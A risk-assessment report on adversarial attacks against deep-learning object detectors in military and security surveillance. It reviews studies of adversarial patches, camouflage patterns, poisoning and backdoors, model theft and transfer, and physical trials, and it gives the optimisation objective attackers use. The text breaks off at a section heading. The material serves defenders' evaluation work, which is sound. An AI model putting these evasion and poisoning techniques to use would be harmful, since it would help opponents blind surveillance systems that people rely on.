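# Risk assessment for deep-learning visual detection in defence and security surveillance

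## How automated visual detection works and where it can be attacked

Automated visual detection uses a computer model to find chosen kinds of object, such as vehicles, people or weapons, in images and video. Current systems rely on deep learning. Engineers collect many thousands of images in which people have marked the objects of interest, and a training program adjusts the internal numbers (the weights) of a neural network until the network's output matches those marks. The trained model, called a detector, takes a new image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "vehicle") and a confidence score. Armed forces and security services use detectors because their cameras record far more than their staff can watch, and this reliance gives an opponent a reason to make the detectors fail.

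Much of the military work concerns detection from the air. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested public detectors on drone and ground-camera footage of tanks, armoured carriers, cars and people. The researchers come from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and several European defence firms. *SULAND v2* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting surface landmines from drones and ground robots, and *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) surveys a decade of work on recognising people from above. On the ground, operators often rely on thermal cameras, alone or paired with ordinary ones, for perimeter security and night-time monitoring, according to Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*.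 Checkpoints use the same kind of model to find prohibited items in X-ray images of baggage.

### From the sensor to the reviewer

Suppose that a drone films a road where a military truck stands half under some trees. The sensor turns the scene into a grid of numbers. Whatever lies outside the frame or behind the foliage never enters the system, and neither does any detail finer than a pixel. Software on the drone usually compresses the video to fit it into a radio link, which removes more detail. The detector's own input is often smaller again: Liezenga and colleagues ran their models on images of 640 by 640 pixels. If an operator shrinks a frame 3,840 pixels wide to that width, a truck 60 pixels long arrives as 10 pixels. (Some systems cut the frame into tiles instead, which keeps the detail and costs computing time.)

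The detector then locates objects and assigns each one a class. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a TNO study of tampered training data, treats these as separate tasks. A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a model that only labels whole pictures. It may return no box for the truck, too many boxes, a box in the wrong place, or a box with the wrong class. Boxes with a low score are removed, and only the list of remaining boxes goes on to the next stage.

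In video, a tracker links the detection boxes from successive frames into one path, so that a truck is counted once rather than thirty times a second. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that an attack which suppresses detection in one frame may achieve little if the tracker recovers the target's identity over time. But a tracker can also introduce errors, such as swapping the identities of two people who cross paths or continuing a false trajectory long after the false detection that started it.

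Software then applies a rule that selects which tracks become alerts, such as a vehicle staying inside a marked zone for more than ten seconds. Where several sensors watch the same ground, a fusion step first combines their outputs into one decision. Finally, a person receives the alert, typically as a still or a short clip with a box drawn on it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an older report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, bases its scenario on this arrangement. In that scenario, analysts can look at only a small share of the feeds, so software goes through all of them and people confirm the positive detections. By then, hours of video have been reduced to a few clips, and no later stage recovers what an earlier one dropped, except for short gaps that a tracker can bridge or a second sensor can fill.

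### Scores, thresholds and rare targets

A confidence score usually runs from 0 to 1. It can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against images like those the system processes in use and found, for example, that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 contain the stated object. The operator or the supplier sets a threshold, and the system reports only detections that score above it.

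Suppose a detector gives a half-covered truck a score of 0.42 and a nearby farm trailer 0.47. With the threshold at 0.5, it reports neither and misses the truck. At 0.4, it reports both, and the trailer is a false alarm. No threshold would make it report only the truck, because the trailer scores higher. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires a better model, better training images or another sensor.

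The usual published benchmark score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a detector finds objects with how correctly it names them, across the whole range of thresholds. A buyer cannot work out from this score how many trucks the detector misses at the chosen threshold.

When targets are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 100,000 vehicles pass a set of cameras in a day and 10 are hostile, a detector that reports 95% of the hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest will produce, on average, 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Just under 1% of the alerts would be real, although the supplier could truthfully advertise 95% detection. At thirty seconds per alert, one reviewer would need more than eight hours to check them all. For half of the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate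 would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hostile vehicles. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, reviewers would get 8 true alerts among 108. Two hostile vehicles a day would go unreported, up from one every two days. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what a missed vehicle can do and how many reviewers there are, so it can't be decided from a benchmark.

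### Where an attacker can reach the system

An attacker can interfere with the chain at six points: the scene, the sensor, the data link, the training data, the model file and the reviewer. These differ mostly in the access the attacker needs.

Changing the scene requires the least access, because the attacker needs to reach only the object and its surroundings, not the defender's computers. The attacker can use netting, paint, printed patterns or dummies. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, treats access to the physical environment where a system collects its data as one level of access to the model. At the sensor, an attacker can dazzle, obscure or damage the camera. On the data link, jamming stops the images, and an intruder could in principle alter them on the way. Zhang and colleagues left altered images out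 of their scenario, reasoning that an opponent able to rewrite pixels inside a military network can also do more destructive things there. They assumed that the attack would have to come through the physical world.

Training data and model files are exposed to attack long before deployment. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga and colleagues describe how military developers are adopting the civilian practice of starting from public image collections and ready-made models, because building everything from scratch takes too long or is impossible. The paper also assumes that nobody checks every image in a large public collection. As MITRE notes, someone can tamper with a model file without changing the model's ordinary behaviour. An acceptance test on ordinary images would then show nothing unusual.

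The human reviewer is the last point of attack. Many false alarms use up the reviewer's attention, and a convincing dummy may fool the reviewer as well as the detector.

### The standard classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2, provides the common vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Detectors, including models for thermal and radar images, fall under its heading of predictive AI; chatbots and other generative systems have a separate scheme. The attack classes most relevant to a detector are evasion, poisoning and model theft.

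In an evasion attack, the attacker causes a wrong output by changing the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a patterned cover on a truck could make the detector miss the truck or label it as a bus. The attack's success depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model, which can range from everything to nothing.

Attackers poison a model during training by tampering with the images, their labels or the model's weights. One form of poisoning, the backdoor, makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, so the same attacker must gain access to the supply chain and then place the trigger in the scene.

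Model theft, which NIST calls "model extraction", means obtaining information about a model's weights or design, for instance from its answers to repeated queries. NIST's taxonomy classifies it as a privacy attack. Theft alone does not hide anything from the detector, but an attacker with an offline copy can, as MITRE points out, test an attack where the victim is unlikely to notice and then carry it out at a time of their choosing.

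A risk assessment has to cover two things that Vassilev and colleagues leave out of their taxonomy. They treat ordinary break-ins to the computers that run the model as a matter for conventional cybersecurity, and they do not include failures that no attacker caused, such as inaccuracy.

ATLAS lists techniques that cover much of the same ground and grades the evidence for each. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the grades: "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" ranks above that, and "realized" means that real attackers have used it. The July 2026 release lists evasion under two names, "Evade AI Model" for the act and "Craft Adversarial Data" for the preparation, and includes missed detections among the possible effects. Both are graded "realized". One level down, manual modification, in which the attacker alters the input by hand through trial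 and error, is also "realized", but the three entries for changes computed by an optimisation algorithm are only "demonstrated". Evasion in general is also a broad category that includes attacks on malware scanners and biometric checks, so its "realized" grade is not evidence that anyone has hidden a tank with a computed pattern.

Past cases in the NIST taxonomy also show that attackers often use simple methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had flagged as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasion attempts, which used techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them with masks or pictures of other people. However, a collection of cases can include only attacks that somebody noticed, so successful evasions are the most likely to be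 missing.

### Failure without an attacker

Detectors also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training images and what the system meets in use. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage. Only their consortium holds the footage, so no public model could have trained on it. The drone footage came from a military site in France and the ground footage from near Kongsberg in Norway, and the conditions included snow, rain and partial cover by trees. The researchers merged all the labels into two classes, person and vehicle, so the detectors did not have to distinguish between types of vehicle. The best model approached an average precision of 30 out of 100 on both the drone and the ground footage. Every model struggled with small objects in the drone footage. Extra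 training on civilian drone images of Chinese cities raised scores on the drone footage but lowered them on the ground footage.

No attack was involved. A trial of an evasion attack on such a detector needs this baseline, because otherwise evaluators will blame the pattern for misses that snow and distance would have caused anyway.

A deliberate attack and a distribution shift, such as one caused by snow, may look identical in the system's log. Snow affects hostile and harmless vehicles alike and does not adapt, but an opponent who finds a condition in which the detector fails will use it again, and for the targets that matter most. An average miss rate over varied weather is therefore a fair forecast of misses due to weather, but it underestimates how many an opponent will cause.

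### Hiding, decoys and the silence of misses

An opponent can try to hide real targets, causing misses, or put out decoys, causing false alarms. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as compatible but study only hiding. Decoys take up the defender's time, and enough of them may force the defender to ignore the system, in which case real targets go unseen as well. MITRE lists a related technique, "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data", and grades it only "feasible", although dummy tanks were in use long before automated detectors.

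When a decoy such as a plywood tank triggers an alert, a reviewer who recognises it learns something about the opponent. Reviewers are unlikely to notice a target the system missed, because they usually see only what it reported.

In the earlier example, hiding hostile vehicles would barely change the number of alerts. On an ordinary day, the 100,000 vehicles produce about 1,009 alerts. If the opponent finds a cover that halves the detection rate, true alerts fall from 9.5 to just under 5 and the total falls to about 1,005. If the cover hides every hostile vehicle, the total is 1,000. Assuming false alarms occur independently, their number would vary by about 30 from day to day by chance, so neither change would stand out. By contrast, 500 decoys that the detector reports at the same 95% rate would add 475 alerts, which the staff would notice within hours.

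Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to send out a software update. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the attack in the first place, calling the time "highly variable" and dependent on luck, the frequency of spot checks or statistical alerts.

Spot checks of unreported material are weak when targets are rare. If five hostile vehicles go unreported among about 99,000 others, a reviewer who checks a random 1% must look at about 990 vehicles for a one-in-twenty chance of seeing any of the five. Driving one's own vehicles past the cameras is a quicker test. If the system reports 10 out of 20 where it used to report 19, something has gone wrong. This test can reveal the effects of snow, a dirty lens or a model that has got worse overall, but not an adversarial pattern or a backdoor, because the defender's own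 vehicles carry neither the pattern nor the trigger. To find those, the defender needs a source of information that does not pass through the detector, such as a different kind of sensor, a road patrol or a person who watches some of the raw footage.

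## Laboratory experiments on digital images

The cheapest way to study an evasion attack is to run it entirely on a computer. A researcher adds an adversarial pattern (one computed to mislead a detector, unlike ordinary camouflage) to existing photographs or video and compares the detector's output with and without it. The pattern is never printed or filmed, so lenses, weather and radio links can't distort it. Such an experiment can cover thousands of images and hold everything else constant, which a field trial can't. It also favours the attacker, sometimes heavily, so a digital result means little unless the reader knows what information the researchers gave the attacker and what they let the attacker change.

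### How an attacker computes a pattern

An attack program adjusts the pattern in many small steps, without changing the detector's weights, until the detector's score for the target falls. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel.

A pattern that works in one photograph is of little use, because the next camera will see the target from another distance, at another angle and in different light. Attackers therefore look for the pattern that gives the lowest score on average over many viewing conditions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, a study of attacks on vehicle detection, set out the usual form of this objective. Simplified, it is:

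$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,S\big(I(p,c)\big)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is a candidate pattern, *p*\* is the best one, and *c* is one set of viewing conditions (distance, angle, lighting and so on) drawn from the range *C* that the attacker simulates. *I*(*p*, *c*) is the image of the target carrying the pattern under those conditions, and *S* is the detector's confidence score for the target in that image. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all draws of *c*, and "arg min" means the pattern that makes this average smallest.

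Lou and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. The attacker can average only over simulated conditions, and simulators simplify the real world, especially its lighting. The average can also hide failures. For example, one pattern might lower the score to 0.1 in three conditions out of four but leave it at 0.9 in the fourth, while another lowers it to 0.35 in all four. An attacker using the formula would choose the first pattern, whose average is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the detector would report the first target in one condition out of four and never report the second. Lou and colleagues propose a method that finds the conditions where a pattern fails and corrects for them. Until attackers routinely use such a method, a defender who sees the same target from several angles and distances has a fair chance of getting a view in which the pattern fails.

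In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model, so they compute the pattern on a substitute and hope that it also works on the real one, which is called transfer. Transfer happens because detectors trained on similar images for a similar task come to rely on some of the same visual features, so a pattern that suppresses a shared feature lowers the score in both models. If the models rely on different features, the pattern may have no more effect than ordinary printed cloth.

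### Two TNO experiments with full knowledge

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020) describes an attempt by researchers from TNO, several universities and the Dutch defence ministry to hide parked aircraft from a detector that searches aerial images. The researchers had the complete model of the detector, YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family of fast detectors. They computed patterns on 2,200 image tiles containing aeroplanes and tested them on another 850, in five arrangements that varied the size, number, position and colourfulness of the patterns.

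Anything laid on an aeroplane covers part of it, so the researchers repeated each test with random noise of the same size. The largest pattern reduced average precision (mAP for a single class) to 5.6 out of 100, but the same area of noise reduced it to 52.3, so about half of the loss came from covering the aircraft. With a smaller pattern, the score was 37.8, compared with 94.0 for noise, so about nine-tenths of the loss was due to the pattern itself. In another arrangement, the pattern lowered the score only from 99.0 to 83.3.

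Adhikari and colleagues used the detector's own output on the untouched images as the correct answer, which fixes the starting score at 100. The scores therefore measure how much the pattern reduced detection, not how many aeroplanes the detector would have found without it. They did not print the pattern, but they expected a physical version to work about as well.

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO digitally added one pattern to the whole video frame, faint enough that an untrained viewer would probably not notice it. Their footage showed seven military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV at 1,000 to 4,500 metres, filmed in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night. They trained a YOLOv3 detector for each of the three conditions, then used full knowledge of the detector to compute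 the pattern.

A pattern computed on two of the vehicles also worked on the other seven. In daytime infrared, it cut the average mAP for those seven from 62 to 2. The median cut was above 95%, as the paper's abstract states. Based on the per-vehicle results, the median cut was about 89% for infrared at night and 78% for visible light. Another pattern, computed at a single distance, cut mAP by 89% on average at the other distances. In the same test, random noise of equal strength had almost no effect and a scrambled copy of the pattern cut mAP by 16%, so most of the loss came from the pattern's structure. Some of the percentages overstate the attack's effect. For one vehicle the cut was 100%, but the detector had scored only 11 on it before the attack.

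The patterns largely stopped working when the team tested them with another sensor or at another time of day. The pattern made for daytime infrared cut mAP by 39% at night and by 29% in visible light. The visible-light pattern cut mAP by only 7% and 2% in the two infrared conditions. An attacker who had copied one camera's model would have gained little against the other camera.

This attack requires altering the video between the camera and the detector, which takes an insider, a tampered update or access to the hardware, so the results do not show that paint can hide a tank at four kilometres. Van Lier and colleagues rate the probability as low and the consequences as severe. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga and colleagues also consider noise injection into an operational military system improbable because of its cybersecurity. They therefore studied printed triggers combined with poisoned training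 data, and found that the attack needed a substantial share of tampered images. In a risk assessment, the 2024 figures belong under compromised systems. The 2020 study is a closer model for an opponent who has access only to the target.

### What the attacker needs to know

Few opponents will have either the whole model or no information about it. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested the cases in between. They trained a small network that classified 73% of images correctly, then attacked it with varying amounts of information. An attacker with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who had the training images and knew the network's design, but not its weights, reduced it to 10%. Accuracy fell to 15% when the attacker knew only the design, and to 16% when the attacker had only the training images. An attacker with neither, who had to collect images and guess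 the design, still reduced it to 18%. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy was 20%.

In these results, secrecy gave very little protection. The uninformed attack had an effect of 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for an attack with full knowledge. However, the experiment differed greatly from surveillance. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes, where random guessing scores 10%. The network was simple and only labelled whole pictures, and the attacker could change every pixel. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on the models it uses.

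Tests on full-size detectors since then show that the target's design matters much more than RAND's figures suggest. In *AdvSerial*, a study of roadside cameras that detect pedestrians, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed patterns on each of five detectors and tested them on the others. The patterns transferred well between related detectors, and one made on YOLOv5 caused YOLOv2 to fail in 87% of cases. Patterns made on YOLO models succeeded in only 4% to 30% of cases against Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Patterns made on D-DETR, which uses the transformer design behind today's language models, succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, but the rate in the opposite direction was 16% to 62%.

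These figures need some caution. Elsewhere in the same paper, the team's own YOLOv2 pattern has a success rate of 79% against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 30%. All the detectors were also trained on the same public image collection, COCO, so the supposedly uninformed attacker is closer to RAND's case in which the attacker knows the training images but not the detector's design. A military detector trained on its owner's footage should be a harder target, although less so if its developers started from a public model, as many do.

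*AdvSerial* shows that a detector that resists old adversarial patterns may still be vulnerable to a new one. Huang and colleagues tested six patterns that other groups had optimised for YOLOv2 and published. On YOLOv2, the patterns caused failures in 40% to 69% of cases, against 13% to 17% for plain white, plain grey and random noise. Small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, released between 2023 and 2025, still found 92% to 98% of the people wearing the same six patterns. A supplier could run that second test and report that its detector resists adversarial patterns. But Huang and colleagues' newer pattern, also made on YOLOv2, reduced the share of people found to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10. It did hardly better than the old patterns against YOLOv12, which still found 92%.

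In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for the detectors also had little effect, lowering the mAP of YOLOv8 through YOLOv11 by 3 to 4 points. Adding naturally occurring types of image noise to the patched images increased the loss to between 17 and 21 points. The comparison includes no result for noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the larger loss was due to the patches.

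Transfer studies often lack a control. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patterns made on older convolutional detectors against transformer models that classify whole images. It left for future work a comparison with random noise and harmless patches, which would separate a real attack from ordinary sensitivity to clutter. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of vehicles seen from almost directly overhead, does better by comparing each model with its own size-matched control, because the same object may disturb one model more than another even if its surface carries no attack.

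### Patterns that look like camouflage

Many of these studies use garish patterns that a sentry would notice. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tests whether a pattern can mislead a detector while resembling ordinary military camouflage. The researchers restricted the optimisation to a fixed set of printable colours and to shapes like those of existing splinter designs. Their controls were random patterns in the same style and colours, so the comparison isolates the effect of the optimisation.

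When the team pasted the patterns onto people in photographs, optimisation reduced average precision only slightly, from 45 with random camouflage to between 39 and 42. It made much more difference on computer-generated people whose clothes carried the pattern, where the detector scored between 59 and 70 against random camouflage and between 26 and 29 against the optimised version. The team had computed the patterns on a single version of YOLOv10, but across models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 the average loss was 37 points, with a range from 18 to 51.

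Small models sometimes seemed to resist attacks better than large ones, mostly because their scores were lower to begin with. Within a family, the smallest model scored about 20 points lower on the harmless patterns. Comparisons of detectors should therefore include the score under attack as well as the drop.

The effect depended on exact colours. Repainting an optimised pattern in another camouflage palette removed nearly all of it, and altering a single colour could change average precision by up to 17 points. This sensitivity matters because cloth fades, gets muddy and is seen in evening light, and the researchers explicitly do not claim physical stealth. Still, the work weakens the assumption that a person looking at the target would always recognise an adversarial pattern as odd.

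### Do newer detectors resist better?

Until recently, a detector could find only the classes its developers had trained it on. An open-vocabulary detector accepts a typed description, such as "person carrying a box", and looks for matching regions in the image. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and generates an answer, which can include the coordinates of a bounding box. Both types attract buyers because they can search for new objects without retraining.

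Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested 11 such models in the same way, using a separate white-box pattern for each. They used images containing exactly one person, and counted a failure only if the model still located that person when a plain grey square replaced the pattern. This excludes failures caused by covering the person or by the model's ordinary mistakes. They tested the models on 331 images similar to those used to compute the patterns, and then on 999 street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle.

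| Type of model | Models tested | Attack success, similar images | Attack success, street scenes | Share of failures with no box at all (similar images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors with fixed classes | 3 | 62–78% | 39–86% | 86–95% |
| Open-vocabulary detectors | 3 | 18–64% | 25–62% | 54–86% |
| Vision-language models that use a special marker to begin a box | 2 | 55–58% | 15–35% | 97–98% |
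| Vision-language models that write coordinates as ordinary text | 3 | 9–20% | 6–40% | 0–8% |

No generation of detectors reliably resists the pattern. Results vary widely within the groups, and one open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, did better, at 18%, than three of the five vision-language models. Among the fixed-class detectors, YOLO26 did better than the older YOLO11, but the pattern still succeeded against it in 65% of cases on the similar images.

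Part of the test set consisted of 41 photographs of people wearing adversarial shirts that other researchers had designed against earlier detectors. The shirts had no visible effect on the 11 models, each of which found at least 95% of the wearers. When Liang and colleagues added patterns made for the models themselves, two of the YOLO detectors and one vision-language model missed every wearer they had found with the grey square in place. A new detector may therefore resist older patterns only because nobody has yet designed a pattern against it.

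The models that write coordinates as ordinary text appear to be the exception, with attack success rates of 20% or less on the similar images. According to Liang and colleagues, the attack can make a box disappear in the other models by suppressing a single element, either a confidence score or a marker. The models that write coordinates as text have no such element and produce coordinates whether or not the target is visible, so the attack can only move the box off the person, which is harder.

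This is a doubtful advantage for surveillance. Every test image contained a person, so the experiment did not measure how these models respond to an empty road, and a model that always draws a box would raise a false alarm on every empty frame. Allowing the model to answer "nothing there" may give the attacker a way to suppress detections. The results for MiniCPM-V, the most resistant model, are slight evidence of this. The attack succeeded in 9% of cases with the original instruction, and the same pattern succeeded in 20% to 43% with three reworded instructions. The share of images with no box rose from under 1% to between 7% and 9%.

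The paper's ranking of failures also does not suit security cameras. Liang and colleagues regard a missing box as the least dangerous failure because the next system in the chain can detect that it has received nothing. That holds for a robot working where a person is known to be present. A perimeter camera, however, returns no boxes for most of the night, so a missing box looks the same as an empty scene. A misplaced box at least produces an alert, and a reviewer who opens the clip may see the intruder standing beside it. For surveillance, the fixed-class detectors and the models with a marker therefore fail in the worst way, since nearly all their failures on the similar images were missing boxes.

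In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), retraining YOLOv10 on attacked images only partly restored its performance against further patterns. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that attacks designed with a defence in mind get past many existing defences.

### From a digital score to a rate in the field

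A white-box test on a computer gives the attacker a perfect copy of the model and perfect colours. If a pattern made under those conditions has hardly more effect than a grey square, a printed copy is unlikely to do better. The digital result is therefore a rough upper limit on that pattern's effect against that detector. A large effect shows that the weakness exists and that an opponent with enough information could look for a way to exploit it.

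The limit is only rough because it applies to the attack and scenes tested. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, success rates rose for 5 of the 11 models when the images changed to street scenes, in one case from 20% to 40%. The researchers also tried only to suppress the output. An attack designed to move boxes might succeed more often against the models that seemed strongest, so a low success rate is good evidence of resistance to the attack tested but weaker evidence of resistance to others.

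A high attack success rate on digital images is little evidence of how often a deployed system would fail. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, digital patterns reduced detection to nearly zero on all three aerial models, but the printed versions reduced it far less. The failure rate in the field also depends on whether the opponent can obtain the model or a closely related one, whether the pattern faces the camera, and whether anyone attempts the attack at all. Experiments on stored images measure none of these factors, so multiplying a digital success rate by the number of hostile vehicles would give a figure that looks precise but has no basis.

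Most of these studies also report results per image, while a security service needs to detect vehicles and people. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern defeats the detector in 99% of video frames, the detector will still identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a good algorithm to follow it. This assumes that failures occur at random, but frames a thirtieth of a second apart look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for much longer, until its angle or distance changes enough to expose it.

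## Outdoor and physical trials

In a physical trial, researchers make a pattern, place it on or near a real object, film the scene and run a detector on the footage. This exposes the pattern to conditions that a digital test leaves out. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and cloth distorts the pattern when it folds. Dust and glare hide detail, and the attacker does not control the camera's distance or angle. Because trials are expensive, most involve a few vehicles at one or two sites. The teams printed different things and counted different outcomes as success, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

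### RAND's desert trial

Zhang and colleagues tested printed patterns on a Jeep Wrangler in the high desert. A professional photographer used a drone to film the Jeep from ground level up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove around a property with buildings and trees. The team attached patterns to the Jeep and laid some on the ground along its route. For comparison, they also filmed the Jeep with no patterns in the scene.

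The researchers then ran three Faster R-CNN detectors on the video. One had been trained on satellite photographs, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in a desert. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building. Even so, each detector drew a box around the Jeep in most frames when no pattern was in view. The researchers had complete knowledge of the detectors when they computed the patterns.

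The digital patterns cut the mAP of all three detectors to nearly zero, but the printed versions had an effect only up to a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve them clearly from higher up. Even in the published example from 100 feet, two of the detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, so a reviewer would still have received a picture of it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) more bluntly calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". It almost certainly describes the same trial as the RAND report. Its five authors all worked on that report, and both publications have the same Jeep model, training collections, attack method and drone photographer. A risk assessment should therefore count the trial once.

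The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as an effect. Hartnett and colleagues looked for frames in which a printed pattern worked as it had on the computer, attracting many false detections and suppressing real ones nearby, and found none in 22 video sequences. Zhang and colleagues counted any disturbance of the box around the Jeep. Most of the Hartnett footage came from 400 feet, a height at which Zhang's team also saw no effect. The accounts still conflict on one point, because Hartnett's team says that the patterns caused neither false alarms nor misses, but a second box on one vehicle is strictly a false alarm. Neither account gives a failure rate for the printed patterns or describes a frame in which one made the detector miss the Jeep.

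The near-zero digital scores are also less alarming than they seem. With the larger of two patterns in the image, the mAP of the detector trained on Humvee pictures fell from 71 to 2, but its average recall, roughly the share of real targets that receive a well-placed box, fell only from 77 to 73. The pattern filled the images with false detections, but most Humvees still received boxes. This recall score allows up to 100 boxes per image, including weak ones that an operator's threshold might remove, so some Humvees could still have gone unreported. The detector trained on aircraft photographs did lose its targets, with recall falling from 62 to 1, although random noise of the same size alone reduced it to 38. The satellite-trained detector had an mAP of only 5 before any attack.

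The attack was a poor choice for hiding a vehicle in any case, because it increases detector errors of every kind, including false detections. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a pattern that causes false detections on the Jeep only replaces one box with several.

Scale was probably the main reason the printed patterns failed. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a square pattern 160 pixels wide would need to be 48 metres wide on the ground. The printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that. In a digital check on one image, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets did produce false detections, so the printing alone can't explain the failure.

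Zhang and colleagues conclude that an opponent would need patterns at least the size of football fields to defeat detection from a distant aircraft, which would rule out using them on moving vehicles. That estimate extrapolates from one drone camera and one kind of pattern. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, and an aircraft with a long lens can record a distant vehicle in as much detail as a small drone does at 100 feet. A risk assessment should therefore not treat the 100-foot limit as a safe distance. The number of pixels across the target transfers better to other systems.

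The trial is good evidence that a pattern computed for one scale and printed at another will fail. It is much weaker evidence that an attack would fail if the opponent knew roughly how high the cameras fly and designed the pattern for that height. Hartnett and colleagues do not claim that every physical attack on an overhead detector would fail.

### Trials that report success

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repeat attacks from other publications. They reproduced many but not all, and suspect that some published results were "likely cherry-picked examples". Reports of successful attacks therefore need close reading too.

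In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues reported one of the first physical attacks on a detector that finds cars in overhead images. They made patterns and installed them on and near real cars, accounting for lighting, weather and season. They concluded that such attacks were a realistic threat to these detectors.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports figures for a similar attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the target detector, YOLOv3, a 2018 design with extra training on overhead photographs of cars. The footage shows three cars, parked and moving, in sun and shade, from about 40 metres up at one site and from a drone at about 60 metres at the other. Both heights are above the limit that RAND found, so that limit does not hold for every pattern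 and camera. The attack also had a different aim. The pattern was meant to lower the detector's objectness score, its estimate that a box contains any object at all, rather than to increase errors in general.

Woo and Lee measure physical success with an objectness score ratio:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{average score in frames with the pattern}}{\text{average score in frames without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect and 0 means complete suppression. The abstract gives a range of 0.197 to 0.343, but this covers only one arrangement of the patterns at one of the two sites. At the other site, the same arrangement gave 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75, depending on the car and the light. Across all conditions, the ratio ranged from about 0.20 to 0.75.

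The ratio compares average scores with and without the pattern, so an operator cannot work out from it how often the detector will miss the car. If a car scores 0.9 on average without the pattern, a ratio of 0.34 means that the average falls to about 0.31 with it. If every frame scores 0.31, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 never reports the car. But if a third of the frames still score 0.9 and the rest score close to zero, the average is about the same and the detector reports the car in one frame out of three.

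Woo and Lee report no printed control, so their physical results include any loss in detection caused simply by covering or surrounding the car. That loss was large in their digital tests, where the detector's mAP was 56 on untouched images. In the arrangement that later performed best in print, the optimised pattern reduced mAP to 6 and a random pattern reduced it to 20, about 72% of the optimised pattern's effect. In the other two arrangements, the random pattern produced about 59% and 37% of the effect. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Their objectness scores support that claim better, since random patterns caused at most about 40% of the fall in those scores, but lost detections matter more to a buyer.

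The arrangement that worked best on the computer also did worse than another when both were printed. A test team that takes only the strongest digital attack into the field may therefore miss a more effective printed one and wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

These two successes may not be independent. The caption to Woo and Lee's physical results cites Du and colleagues, and it is unclear whether the figures or only the method came from the earlier study. Until that is settled, it is safer to treat the two as one body of evidence. The sample is also small, since at 25 frames a second the 7,351 frames amount to about five minutes of video of three cars.

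### How much of the effect comes from the pattern

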